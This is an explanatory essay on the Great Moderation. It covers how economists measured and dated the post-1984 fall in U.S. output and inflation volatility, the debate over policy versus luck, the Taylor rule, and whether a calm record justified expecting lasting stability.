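# The Great Moderation and the inference that economic calm would last

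## What economists saw after 1984 and why many expected it to last

The Great Moderation was a fall in the volatility of output and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. From about 1984, the United States economy grew more evenly than it had in the 1960s or 1970s, and prices rose at a steadier pace. Most other rich countries saw similar changes at around the same time. The calm lasted more than two decades. In late 2007, as a global financial crisis took hold, the United States entered the Great Recession, which lasted until mid-2009. Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2014), in *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation*, describe the recession's severity and length as unprecedented in the postwar record.

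Many economists had expected the calm to continue, and some had published their reasons. Their measurements were mostly sound, but their inference from those measurements needs examining because it is so common. People often conclude that a system is probably safe because it has behaved well for a while. A track record, in this sense, is the observed outcomes from which someone infers future safety, and the American economy after 1984 had an unusually good one.

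### Growth, volatility, shocks and regimes

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians publish it every quarter and correct it for price changes. Economists track its growth rate either from one quarter to the next or over four quarters, and studies of the Great Moderation use both. An economy that grows 0.85 percent a quarter grows about 3.4 percent a year. Inflation is the growth rate of the price level.

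A recession is a period when economic activity shrinks. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research organization, sets the official dates of U.S. recessions. A common rule of thumb instead defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

Volatility is how widely a series swings around its mean. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If one economy grows by 2, 4, 2 and 4 percent in successive years and another by −1, 7, −1 and 7, both average 3 percent. The first has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while the second has a standard deviation of 4 and shrinks in two of the four years.

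The remaining terms come from statistical models of growth. Blanchard and Simon (2001), in *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility*, used about the simplest one available:

Δy(t) − g = a · [Δy(t−1) − g] + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is growth in the current quarter, g is average growth, and a is the fraction of last quarter's deviation from the average that carries over into this one. The shock, ε(t), is the remaining movement, which the model could not predict from past data. Economists can only estimate shocks in this sense, and a different model would give different estimates. People tend to picture named events instead, such as the oil price rises of the 1970s, the most obvious example in Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation*. The coefficient a describes propagation, the way a shock spreads through the economy over later quarters.

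A regime is a period in which g, a and the typical size of the shocks stay constant, and a structural break is a date when any of them changes. If σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, the standard deviation of growth in this model is σ/√(1 − a²). Growth can therefore become steadier if the shocks get smaller or if their effects fade faster.

### The record from 1984 to 2007

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, calculated four-quarter growth in American GDP from 1960 to 2001. Their figures by decade were these:

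| Period | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Average growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1969 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1970–1979 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1980–1989 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 1990–2001 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Average growth barely changed after the 1970s, but the swings around it shrank by more than 40 percent between the last two rows. Grouping the data by decade obscures when the change happened, because the 1980s began with two recessions and ended in calm. Stock and Watson split the data at the start of 1984, the date that formal tests favoured, and found that the standard deviation of growth in the later years was 59 percent of its earlier value.

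The change extended well beyond GDP. By the same comparison, the standard deviation of employment growth fell to 62 percent of its earlier level and that of spending on house-building to 52 percent. Across Stock and Watson's 168 data series, the typical series had a standard deviation in the 1990s about a quarter below its full-sample value. One of the exceptions, important for anyone who equates calm with safety, was the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, which varied slightly more after 1984 than before.

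Inflation also became steadier. Stock and Watson found that the standard deviation of year-to-year changes in the annual inflation rate roughly halved. In *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004) reported that the volatility of quarterly output growth halved and that of quarterly inflation fell by about two thirds. The two inflation figures differ because they measure different things.

Blanchard and Simon found a similar pattern in six of the seven large industrial economies. At the start of their data, the standard deviation of quarterly growth in these six ranged from just under 1.0 percentage point in the United States to 1.5 in Germany. By the late 1990s it was around 0.5 in all six. In Japan, the seventh, volatility fell until the late 1980s, then rose through the slump of the 1990s to above its starting level.

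For most people, the most visible change was that recessions became rarer. The United States had two between 1984 and late 2007, in 1990–91 and in 2001. There had been four in the fifteen years before 1984, two of them deep. The two later recessions each lasted eight months, and unemployment peaked at 7.8 percent after the first and 6.3 percent after the second, according to Conversable Economist's *What Happened to the Great Moderation?* (2014). Expansions also grew longer. The one that ended in 1990 lasted 92 months and the one that ended in 2001 lasted 120, compared with a postwar average of 58.

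Smaller swings should mean fewer recessions, because growth has to fall below zero before a recession can begin, and smaller shocks push it there less often if average growth stays the same. Blanchard and Simon fitted their model separately to 1947–1981 and 1982–2000. Average growth was almost identical in the two periods, at 0.87 and 0.85 percent a quarter, but the standard deviation of the shocks fell from 1.12 to 0.56. If shocks are normally distributed, as they assumed, the chance that a quarter of average growth is followed by a quarter of negative growth is about 22 percent with the earlier period's shocks and 6 percent with the later period's.

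They then simulated 100,000 quarters with each period's values. Expansions averaged 17 quarters with the earlier values and 51 with the later ones. The actual averages were 19 and 36, though the last expansion was still running when they wrote. Next, they exchanged one value at a time between the two periods. Putting the earlier, larger shocks into the later economy cut its average expansion from 51 quarters to 14. Exchanging the average growth rates made little difference, and exchanging the carry-over coefficients would have made the later expansions even longer. So in this model, the smaller shocks accounted for the long expansions. Benjamin Friedman, who discussed the paper when they presented it, made the same point from the raw estimates. He counted 58 shocks larger than 0.9 percentage points between 1947 and 1984, and four from 1985 on.

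### Who expected the calm to last

Blanchard and Simon made the clearest forecast in 2001. They wrote that the decline in output volatility was steady and broad enough that "a major reversal appears unlikely", and that recessions had become much less likely as a result. They were "reasonably confident" that longer expansions would continue. However, they did not predict that the country would avoid a recession in the near future or claim that the business cycle was over, and a recession began that same year.

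Blanchard and Simon expected the calm to last because they saw it as part of a long trend. In their view, volatility had been declining since the 1950s, with an interruption in the 1970s and early 1980s, and a fifty-year trend seems more likely to continue than a fifteen-year lull. They traced the decline to steadier consumption and investment and to a change in how firms managed inventories, but they called these proximate causes and wrote that the deeper ones "remain to be identified". Stock and Watson thought the data fitted a sudden drop in the mid-1980s better. If they were right, the record of calm starts only in 1984, and much of the basis for the forecast disappears.

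The most quoted statement from these years comes from *Macroeconomic Priorities*, the presidential address that Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, gave to the American Economic Association in January 2003. Lucas said that the problem of "depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", and added at once that the solution was many decades old. He took the previous fifty years as his benchmark, and the consumption data behind his central calculation run from 1947 to 2001, a span that includes the turbulent 1970s and the deep recessions of 1973–75 and 1981–82. He never singled out the years after 1984, so the address does not support reading the line as a verdict on the Great Moderation, as later writers often do.

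He asked what share of their consumption people would give up to remove all its fluctuations around the trend, and derived an approximate answer, ½γσ², where γ measures aversion to risk and σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. With γ = 1 and the postwar value of σ, 0.032, the answer is about 0.0005, or one-twentieth of one percent. He therefore thought that better stabilisation could add very little and that economists would do more good by working on taxes and incentives.

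He took the statement about depressions as his premise and gave less argument for it. He attributed much of the postwar stability of output and consumption, compared with the years between the wars, to steadier money and nominal spending, which he credited partly to the economists who had guided policy. These claims describe the past, but calling the problem "solved" also implied that it would not return.

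In February 2004 Bernanke, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) who became its chairman two years later, gave a speech that made the phrase "Great Moderation" widely known. He sorted the explanations into three classes: structural change in the economy, better policy (above all monetary policy, the central bank's setting of interest rates), and good luck, meaning smaller shocks. He thought monetary policy deserved more credit than it was getting, and this made him "optimistic for the future" because he trusted policymakers to remember the lessons of the 1970s.

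DeLong (2003), an economic historian, wrote that the conventional wisdom in his field, so far as there was one, credited the calm to learning about how to conduct monetary policy. He had been teaching his students the same thing, but the follow-up paper he was commenting on, Stock and Watson's *Has the Business Cycle Changed?* (2003), was forcing him to rethink it.

After the crisis, Gadea-Rivas and colleagues wrote that there had been a basic consensus among macroeconomists that the Great Moderation was virtually permanent. They quoted Blanchard and Simon, Lucas, and Bernanke in support, but only the Blanchard and Simon quotation is a forecast about the Great Moderation. Lucas was writing about depressions over the whole postwar period, and the sentence from Bernanke only describes how recessions had become rarer and milder. DeLong's remark is better evidence of a common view, though it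 concerns the cause of the calm and doesn't address how long it would last.

### Doubts at the time

Some economists had warned in print against inferring that the calm would last. Stock and Watson concluded that improved policy explained a modest part of the fall in volatility and that smaller shocks, which they labelled good luck, explained most of it. They expected the part of the calm that came from policy to continue for as long as the policy did. But because most of it appeared to be luck, they reached the "unsettling conclusion" that the quiet years "could well be a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times".

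Bernanke accepted this reasoning but disputed the estimate. If luck was the main cause, he told his audience, then "we have no particular reason to expect" the benign conditions to continue, and volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s. He preferred the policy explanation, but he closed by calling the debate "very much open" and conceding that several of the channels he had proposed were still theoretical possibilities that had not been tested much with any rigor. He and Stock and Watson disagreed about what had caused the calm, but they agreed that its prospects depended on the cause.

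Other objections came up when Blanchard and Simon presented their paper. Robert Hall, a Stanford economist, cautioned against concluding much from so small a sample. He pointed out that volatility had also declined between 1875 and 1929, a longer period than the calm after 1984, before shooting up in the crash. Hall and Edmund Phelps also doubted that quarterly swings were the right thing to measure. An economy can move smoothly from quarter to quarter and still end up far from where forecasters expected. The economy had just been through one of the strongest booms in a century, and forecasts five and ten years ahead had missed by a wide margin.

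Blanchard and Simon's charts also included Japan, a rich economy whose volatility had fallen for a quarter of a century and then climbed all the way back. They called the coincidence with the Japanese slump "intriguing" and left it for later research. Bernanke set Japan aside as a country with a distinctive set of problems. He may have been right about Japan, but one reversal among seven countries is still substantial evidence about how likely reversals are.

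### Earlier announcements that the cycle was tame

In his comment on the paper, Friedman said that people in his lifetime had announced the end of the business cycle "as often as the coming of the messiah". Two of the occasions he may have meant closely resemble the one after 1984.

In 1960 Arthur Burns, an authority on business cycles, used his presidential address to the American Economic Association to argue that the economy was becoming more stable. Equitable Growth's *The Great Depression and the Great Recession in the North Atlantic* quotes his observation that more than twenty-five years had passed since the last financial panic or deep depression, and more than twenty since the last severe recession. According to Blanchard and Simon's summary, he pointed to the shift of jobs and output towards services, better capital markets, households' growing ability to keep spending level when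 their incomes varied, and the income tax and other automatic stabilisers, the parts of the public budget that cushion a downturn without new policy decisions. He expected all of these to keep stabilising the economy. Economists proposed several of the same causes again four decades later.

Burns seemed to be right in the 1960s, when an expansion lasted most of the decade. In 1967 economists held an international conference on whether the business cycle still existed, and its proceedings were published in 1969 as *Is the Business Cycle Obsolete?* A recession began in December 1969. Three more followed by 1982, inflation rose and became erratic, and the standard deviation of growth increased from 2.0 percentage points in the 1960s to 2.7 in the 1970s. Burns chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, during much of a period when, according to Bernanke, economists generally agree that monetary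 policy performed quite poorly.

Blanchard and Simon nevertheless judged that Burns had been "clearly right about the trend", since volatility resumed its decline in the 1980s after what they saw as an interruption in the 1970s. That may be fair, but a forecaster can be right about the trend over forty years and badly wrong about the next fifteen, which matter more to most people who plan around the forecast.

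### The argument in four premises

The inference from the calm after 1984 to lasting safety needs four premises:

1. The volatility of output and inflation fell.
2. The cause of the fall will persist.
3. Smaller fluctuations mean fewer disasters.
4. Calm does not itself raise the risk of a crisis.

Conclusion: the economy is durably safer than it was.

All four have to hold. The first two alone support only the expectation that ordinary quarters will stay quiet. The third extends the claim from ordinary fluctuations to tail risk, the chance of rare and very bad outcomes, which is what most people mean when they ask whether an economy is safe. The fourth rules out the possibility that people respond to quiet times by borrowing more or taking fewer precautions, which would undermine the calm.

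The economists who measured the fall in volatility all accepted the first premise. Hall and Phelps doubted that quarterly data were the right measure, and Lucas did not need the premise because his argument relied on the whole postwar period.

Economists disagreed about whether the calm would last. Blanchard and Simon expected it to, though they did not claim to know the underlying cause. Bernanke expected it to last if policy had caused it and policymakers did not forget what they had learned. Stock and Watson thought most of the fall in volatility could not be counted on to last.

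Nearly everyone accepted a mild form of the third premise, that smaller fluctuations mean fewer recessions. Stock and Watson wrote that lower volatility around the same average growth implies fewer and shorter recessions, which follows almost arithmetically. Blanchard and Simon went further, writing that lower output volatility "suggests lower risk", although by their own account they had measured the decline in "routine" quarter-to-quarter changes. None of them claimed to have shown that financial crises or depressions had become rarer. Lucas did claim that depressions were a thing of the past, but he did not base this on the smaller fluctuations after 1984.

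Nobody in this group defended or denied the fourth premise. Blanchard and Simon came closest to discussing it in their closing paragraph, where they noted that lower risk should change risk premiums (the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets) and precautionary saving (the money households set aside for bad times). They listed these among the implications they hoped to explore next. They did not mention that investors who ask for less compensation and households that save less are also less prepared if the calm ends. Bernanke named only one way the stability might be lost, which was that policymakers would forget what the 1970s had taught them, and he was confident that they would not.

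## How the fall in volatility was detected and dated

The oldest analysis of the fall in volatility that Stock and Watson knew of is an unpublished memorandum that two staff economists at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors wrote in 1990. At the end of the decade, two pairs of researchers, working independently and with different methods, published findings that the volatility of American output growth had dropped sharply in the first quarter of 1984. Their results are the main evidence for the first premise, that volatility fell.

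The drop looks obvious in the raw data. In *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000) found that the variance of quarterly GDP growth (the square of its standard deviation) was more than four times as large from 1953 to the end of 1983 as it was from then to mid-1999. Growth exceeded 1.5 percent in about 30 percent of the earlier quarters and 3.2 percent of the later ones. It was negative in 22 percent of the earlier quarters and 4.8 percent of the later ones.

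Anyone who picks the date on a chart where volatility before and after differs most will find a difference, even if the true volatility never changed. A fair test has to allow for how the date was chosen.

### The break test, step by step

McConnell and Perez Quiros began by fitting growth on its own past value:

Δy(t) = μ + φ · Δy(t−1) + ε(t)

This is Blanchard and Simon's equation rearranged, with φ as the carry-over coefficient. φ was about a third over the whole period. The residuals from the fitted equation are the estimated shocks.

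They then used each residual to estimate the shocks' standard deviation. If shocks are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their average absolute size is σ · √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Multiplying the absolute residual by √(π/2), about 1.25, therefore gives a number that equals σ on average. For example, a residual of −0.8 percentage points gives an estimate of 1.0. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many quarters is not. They preferred absolute values to squares because the result depends less on the shocks being exactly normal.

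They then treated each quarter in the middle 70 percent of the sample, roughly 1960 to 1992, as a candidate break date. Dates near either end were excluded because they leave too few quarters on one side. For each candidate, they averaged these estimates before and after the date and computed a statistic for the gap between the two averages relative to the sampling noise. The estimated break date is the one with the largest statistic. It need not have the largest raw gap, because a few unusual quarters can produce a wide gap that means little.

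Finally, they compared the largest statistic with critical values that the econometrician Donald Andrews had calculated for the maximum over many dates. Allowing for the search makes a large difference, as another of their tests shows. When they checked whether μ and φ had changed at some date, the largest statistic was 6.34. If they had chosen that date in advance, the chance of a value that large would have been about 4 percent under the ordinary test for two coefficients. With the search taken into account, the chance was 55 percent, so they had no evidence of a change in either coefficient.

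The largest test statistic for a break in the size of the shocks was 17.80, at the first quarter of 1984. Based on 1,000 resampled data sets, the probability of a value that large without any break was 0.004. So shocks became smaller, while average growth and propagation stayed about the same.

They also considered whether 1984 simply marked the end of an unusually volatile decade. If the 1970s had been more volatile than the years on either side, the data before 1984 should contain a break where volatility rose. They ran the test separately on the years before and after 1984 and found no further break in either period. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the 1984 break, because tests on shorter samples often miss real changes, and Stock and Watson's figures by decade do show growth becoming more volatile in the 1970s.

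### One sector or many

After dating the break, McConnell and Perez Quiros looked for its source by dividing GDP into goods, services and structures (buildings and other construction). Only goods had become steadier at the time of the break. Within goods, the volatility of growth in durables such as cars and machinery had a break in the first quarter of 1985, but they found no break for nondurables.

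They then recalculated GDP growth as if durable goods had stayed as volatile as they were before 1985, and the break disappeared. When they instead held each sector's share of the economy constant, the break was still there, in the second quarter of 1984, so the economy's gradual shift from goods to services was too small to account for it. Production of durable goods had become less volatile but sales had not, which led the two economists to suspect inventories.

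The durable goods experiment shows that the change in this one sector was large enough to account for the whole break, but it does not rule out changes in other sectors, and later work found many. Kim, Nelson and Piger (2001), in *The Less Volatile U.S. Economy*, found that volatility had fallen in many of the broad production sectors and in final sales of goods. Stock and Watson found a break in the mid-1980s in eight of the seventeen GDP components they tested, including imports and house-building.

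The disagreement matters because a drop confined to durable goods production would count against any explanation that ought to affect the whole economy, such as better monetary policy. Kim and colleagues concluded that the evidence from broad sectors did not rule out any of the main explanations.

### Kim and Nelson's model

Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, started from a model that the econometrician James Hamilton had published ten years earlier. In Hamilton's model the economy is always in one of two states, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate, and it moves between them with fixed probabilities. Nobody observes the state directly, so the researcher uses the growth figures to calculate the probability of each state in each quarter.

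Kim and Nelson added a single change at an unknown date, after which the two average growth rates and the size of the shocks could take new values. Using a Bayesian method, they assigned probabilities to the unknown quantities before looking at the data, then revised them according to how well each possible value accounted for the observed growth. This gave a probability for every possible break date, and the most probable was again the first quarter of 1984. The agreement shows that the date does not depend on the choice of method, but both pairs analysed essentially the same GDP figures, so the second result is not independent evidence.

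The two studies disagreed about what had changed. Kim and Nelson found that the narrowing gap between growth in expansions and in recessions was at least as important as the smaller shocks. McConnell and Perez Quiros also estimated a version of Hamilton's model, in which output shrank by an average of 0.68 percent a quarter in recessions during volatile times and by 0.54 percent in those during calm times. The difference was well within the margin of error, so they found no statistical support for recessions having become milder and wrote that "it is too soon to tell". Their calm years contained only one recession, so the data could hardly have settled the question.

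In his comment, *Has There Been a Change in the Volatility of Real GDP?*, Nelson attributed the disagreement partly to method. McConnell and Perez Quiros tested for a change in average growth rates while taking a break in the size of the shocks as given, whereas the Bayesian approach can test for either change alone. He also conceded that his own results depended on the probabilities he and Kim had assumed at the start.

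### Permanence as an assumption

Nelson's comment also shows that Kim and Nelson's model did not allow a return to high volatility, a possibility central to any forecast. He describes the break as a switch to an "absorbing state", meaning one that the economy cannot leave.

Kim and colleagues used the same device. In each quarter before the break, the probability that the break happens in the next quarter is 1 − q. Once it has happened, the probability of remaining in the new state is 1. They compared this model with one in which volatility never changed, and the data from 1953 to mid-1998 were about 70 million times more probable under the model with a break. They estimated that the variance of the shocks after 1984 was 20 percent of its earlier value.

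A ratio of 70 million to one is overwhelming evidence that volatility had changed, but not that the change was permanent, since neither of the two models allowed volatility to fall and later rise again. A forecaster who used the model with the break would put the chance of a return to the old volatility at zero for any future date, and no amount of later data could raise it. This is a sensible simplification for dating a past event, but a reader could mistake the permanence of the 1984 break for a finding when the model assumed it.

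### The same test on 168 series

Stock and Watson tested whether other measures of the economy changed in volatility at the same time as GDP, which would be unlikely if the fall in GDP volatility were a fluke of one series. They ran break tests on their 168 quarterly series from 1959 to 2001, covering output, employment, housing, prices, interest rates, inventories and the industrial production of five other countries. They regressed each series on its own past values and tested separately for changes in the coefficients and in the size of the shocks.

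About two thirds of the 168 series, more than a hundred, had a significant change in the size of the shocks. With a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about eight. In about 40 percent of the series, the change came between 1983 and 1985. Half the series also had changes in their coefficients, but mostly in the 1970s, too early to explain the calm. The series overlap a good deal. For example, total industrial production includes the production of consumer goods. They therefore provide far fewer than 168 independent confirmations, although the breadth of the change is hard to dispute.

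For GDP itself, Stock and Watson's best estimate of the break date was the second quarter of 1983, three quarters earlier than the date from the other studies. Their 67 percent confidence interval runs from the last quarter of 1982 to the third quarter of 1985, which includes both dates. The usual 95 percent interval runs from the start of 1982 to the end of 1989. They reported the narrower one because estimates of break dates are occasionally far off, which makes 95 percent intervals too wide to be useful. 1984 is therefore a good estimate, with a margin of at least a year or two on either side.

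### A sudden drop or a long decline

The evidence so far is consistent with the view of Blanchard and Simon, who saw the calm as the resumption of a much longer decline in volatility. Stock and Watson pointed out that a test for a sudden break also tends to give a positive result when volatility is drifting downwards. In the first version of their paper, McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998) called the sudden break a "simplifying assumption" and did not rule out a change spread over several quarters.

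Stock and Watson tested whether volatility fell gradually or in a single jump. They modelled the size of the shocks as a straight-line trend plus a possible jump at an unknown date. For GDP, the trend added nothing detectable once they allowed for a jump, while the jump remained highly significant and its estimated date did not change. A steady trend was a better fit for total consumption and the production of nondurable goods, and neither description fitted exports well.

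This favours a sudden drop in GDP volatility, but it is not decisive against Blanchard and Simon. Stock and Watson's data begin in 1959, so they leave out most of the volatile 1950s, when Blanchard and Simon's long decline starts. Blanchard and Simon also proposed a slow decline interrupted by a temporary rise in the 1970s, rather than a straight line. Volatility would then have dropped sharply as it returned to its old path, and a test that allowed only for a straight line and one jump would register that drop as a break. The best evidence against this version is that McConnell and Perez Quiros found no break before 1984, but their test might have missed a moderate rise.

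In the 1998 version of their paper, McConnell and Perez Quiros also tested for a break in volatility in the other six large industrial economies. They found one in Japan in 1976, in Britain in 1987 and in Canada in 1991, but none in France, Germany or Italy. They took the scattered dates to mean that the American break had a domestic cause. The dates would also fit a slow decline that ran at different speeds in different countries, which is closer to Blanchard and Simon's view.

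On the trend reading, a forecaster would expect volatility to keep drifting down and would treat new turbulence as another interruption that would fade. On the break reading, volatility had moved to a lower level around 1984 and would stay there until something moved it again. A forecaster would then have no reason to expect further improvement, and no underlying trend would bring the calm back if turbulence returned.

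### How long the new regime would last

McConnell and Perez Quiros established that the quarters before and after 1984 did not come from the same process. This supports the first premise about as firmly as statistics on a single economy can, and it also helped people interpret new figures. A Hamilton-type model that assumed shocks of constant size almost completely missed the recession of 1990–91, because a dip that small looked like noise by the standards of the 1970s. Once the model allowed for smaller shocks, the recession showed up clearly. McConnell and Perez Quiros still called talk of the "death" or "taming" of the business cycle "at best premature".

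Their results were much less informative about how long the calm would last. Unlike Kim and Nelson's, their version of Hamilton's model allowed the economy to return to high volatility. They estimated the probability of staying in the calm regime from one quarter to the next at 0.99, which implies about a 67 percent chance that the calm would last another ten years. The standard error was 0.01, and at 0.98, one standard error lower, that chance falls to about 45 percent.

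Even these figures suggest more knowledge than the researchers had, since the economy had entered the calm regime once and had never left it. If the chance of a return to high volatility were the same in every quarter and as high as 4.7 percent, the 62 quarters of calm in their data would still occur about one time in twenty. Calm regimes would then last only about five years on average. The same 62 quarters are also compatible with a calm that never ends. Extending the record to the end of 2007 gives 96 quarters but lowers the upper limit only to about 3 percent a quarter, or an average of about eight years.

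The Japanese result shows how a break can mislead a forecaster. McConnell and Perez Quiros reported one break for Japan, in 1976, using data up to early 1997. By 1997, according to Blanchard and Simon's measurements, Japanese volatility had been rising for years. McConnell and Perez Quiros's test was designed to find the most prominent change in a series, so it could miss a later change in the opposite direction. The same limitation applied to tests on American data, which is why Gadea-Rivas and colleagues later reran such tests on data that included the Great Recession.

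A better estimate of how long calm regimes last would require many examples, and the postwar United States had only one, which was still in progress. The remaining approach, on which Bernanke and Stock and Watson agreed, was to find the cause of the drop in volatility and judge whether it would last.

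## Better policy and a changed economy as reasons to expect lasting calm

Either better policy or structural change would give a forecaster some reason to expect the calm to last. A central bank that has learned to control inflation can keep doing so, and an economy that has shifted from manufacturing to services is unlikely to shift back. But either explanation justifies the forecast only if it accounts for much of the fall in volatility and the conditions behind it persist.

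### The Taylor rule

The Federal Reserve steers the economy mainly through the federal funds rate, the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans. When this rate goes up, other borrowing becomes more expensive, people and firms spend less, and inflation tends to fall. A Stanford economist, John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a simple formula for setting it:

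r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which GDP is above or below its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The final 2 is the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that Taylor assumed when the economy is on target. With inflation at 2 percent and GDP on trend, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent, it gives 7 percent. The rate rises by three points when inflation rises by two, so the real rate rises from 2 to 3 percent.

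Taylor based the formula on research comparing policies across nine econometric models. Policies that reacted directly to prices and output kept both steadier than policies that aimed at the money supply or the exchange rate, though results differed across the models on how strong the reaction should be. He chose round numbers for convenience and found that the formula matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 "remarkably well". The main exception was in 1987, when the Federal Reserve lowered interest rates after the stock market crash.

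Most importantly, the formula raises the interest rate by more than inflation rises, a requirement economists call the Taylor principle. Suppose people come to expect inflation of 6 percent instead of 4, for no good reason. If the central bank raises its rate by only 1.5 points, the real rate falls by half a point. Borrowing becomes cheaper, so spending increases, prices rise faster, and the expectation comes true. If the bank instead raises its rate by 3.5 points, the real rate rises by 1.5 points, spending falls, and the expectation turns out to be wrong. With a weak response, changes in belief alone can therefore cause swings in output and inflation, in addition to those caused by shocks.

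### The Federal Reserve before and after 1979

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, and Alan Greenspan succeeded him in 1987. In *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (1998, published in a journal in 2000), Clarida, Gali and Gertler estimated how the Federal Reserve had set interest rates before and after Volcker's appointment. They found that policy had become much more sensitive to expected inflation. In a simple model of the economy, their estimated rule for the earlier period allowed persistent, self-fulfilling swings in inflation and output, while the later rule was stabilising.

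Stock and Watson found a similar change. In their main specification, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by about 0.75 points for each extra point of expected inflation between 1960 and 1978, and by about 1.75 points between 1984 and 2001. These are the two responses in the example above. The estimated response to output also increased, from 0.16 to 0.62, but this matters little for the Taylor principle. In the model that Clarida and colleagues used, the exact condition for ruling out self-fulfilling swings is

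b + c · (1 − β)/κ ≥ 1

where b is the response to expected inflation, c is the response to the output gap, β is the weight that firms give to the future when they set prices, and κ measures how strongly inflation reacts to the output gap. Clarida and colleagues set β at 0.99 and κ at 0.3, so the fraction is about 0.03. Even a response to output of 0.62 adds only 0.02 to the left-hand side, and nearly everything depends on b.

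Mavroeidis (2007), in *Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy*, repeated the analysis behind these findings on the same data, using methods that remain reliable when the data contain little information about the coefficients. The result for the years before 1979 largely held up. For the later years, his best estimates still satisfied the Taylor principle, but the margin of error was so wide that he could not rule out that policy had violated it.

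Mavroeidis thought that good policy might explain the wide margin of error. If the central bank keeps expectations stable, inflation makes few predictable movements, which leaves researchers little evidence for measuring the bank's response. Interest rates that adjust very slowly would have a similar effect, and his data could not settle which explanation was right. So the more successful a policy is, the harder it may be for a forecaster to confirm from the record that the central bank is still following it.

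Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, objected that Clarida and colleagues had used revised data that policymakers did not have at the time. Orphanides, a Federal Reserve economist, instead used the forecasts its staff prepared for the rate-setting committee between 1966 and 1995. From these forecasts, he concluded that the committee responded strongly to expected inflation both before and after 1979. Its mistake in the 1970s was to respond too strongly to an output gap it had misjudged. Productivity growth had slowed, so the economy could produce less than officials believed, and they kept stimulating it to close a gap that was much smaller than they thought.

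Bernanke replied in a footnote that policy was hardly in doubt as a destabilising force, and that this dispute might be more about what policymakers thought they were doing. That answer is reasonable for explaining the 1970s, but the dispute matters more for forecasting. Officials can avoid repeating a weak response to inflation by keeping the response strong, but if the error was misreading the economy, a central bank with a sensible rule could make it again the next time productivity changed unexpectedly.

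### Bernanke's argument from the Taylor curve

Better control of inflation does not obviously make output steadier, but Bernanke used the Taylor curve, another of John Taylor's ideas, to explain how it could. The argument begins with the difference between demand shocks and supply shocks. When consumers lose confidence and spend less, output and inflation both fall, and a cut in interest rates offsets both. When the price of oil jumps, inflation rises while output falls. Raising interest rates to contain inflation then deepens the fall in output, and cutting them to support output adds to inflation.

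Because supply shocks keep occurring, even a central bank that always makes the best possible decision faces a long-run trade-off between steady inflation and steady output. On a chart with the volatility of inflation on the horizontal axis and the volatility of output on the vertical axis, the best attainable combinations form a downward-sloping curve. No policy can reach a point below the curve, and poor policy leaves the economy above it.

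The Taylor curve shows the steadiest output that monetary policy can achieve for each level of inflation volatility. If the Federal Reserve had only begun to care more about inflation, the economy would have moved along the curve, towards steadier inflation and less steady output. But both became steadier after 1984, so either better policy had brought the economy down to the curve from above it, or the curve itself had moved because shocks were smaller or the economy absorbed them better. Bernanke thought both had probably happened, but he argued that policy in the late 1960s and 1970s had been poor enough to account for a significant part of the change.

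Ben Bernanke blamed the instability of the late 1960s and 1970s on two mistaken beliefs among policymakers, which he called "output optimism" and "inflation pessimism". Officials thought they could hold unemployment permanently low, often at 4 percent or less, in return for slightly higher inflation. When inflation rose, they attributed it to unions, large firms and commodity prices, which they thought monetary policy could not control. The two errors reinforced each other because, with unemployment above their unrealistic target, officials saw no sign that the economy was overheating and looked elsewhere for the source of inflation. Periodic attempts to bring inflation down then produced a "go-stop" pattern, in which policy swung between loose and tight and made both output and inflation more volatile.

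This shows that policy could have caused the moderation, but it is weaker evidence that policy did, since a drop onto the curve and a shift of the curve can end at the same point. Bernanke favoured the policy explanation mainly because he could not see why the shocks would have become smaller. Tensions in the Middle East had not eased, and financial crises had struck several regions in the 1990s, whereas central banks around the world had changed their practices in similar ways at about the same time. He also suggested that better policy could make the measured shocks look smaller than they were.

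He acknowledged that the change in policy might have been too gradual to produce such a sharp drop in volatility, and that output had been volatile in the 1950s even though inflation was stable. Labonte (2008) raised another difficulty in *Has the Economy Become Less Volatile Over Time?*, a survey for the United States Congress. Monetary policy mainly affects the business cycle, yet random movements from one quarter to the next had also become smaller.

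Stock and Watson ran the most direct test in their follow-up paper. They simulated the years after 1984 with the Federal Reserve's pre-1979 policy and found that inflation would have been clearly worse but output volatility about the same. In their first paper, they had attributed perhaps 10 to 25 percent of the fall in the variance of output growth to policy. On these estimates, even if good policy were certain to continue, a forecaster could count on only a small part of the calm in output to last.

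### How long good policy lasts

Even the calm that came from better policy would last only if policymakers kept behaving as they had since the early 1980s. Taylor wrote in 1993 that a rule has to stay in place for a reasonably long time to mean anything, and that policymakers must commit to it if they want the public to believe them. He did not want them to follow his formula mechanically, because they have to judge whether a price rise is temporary and respond to events such as the 1987 crash. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell a justified exception from the start of a new policy.

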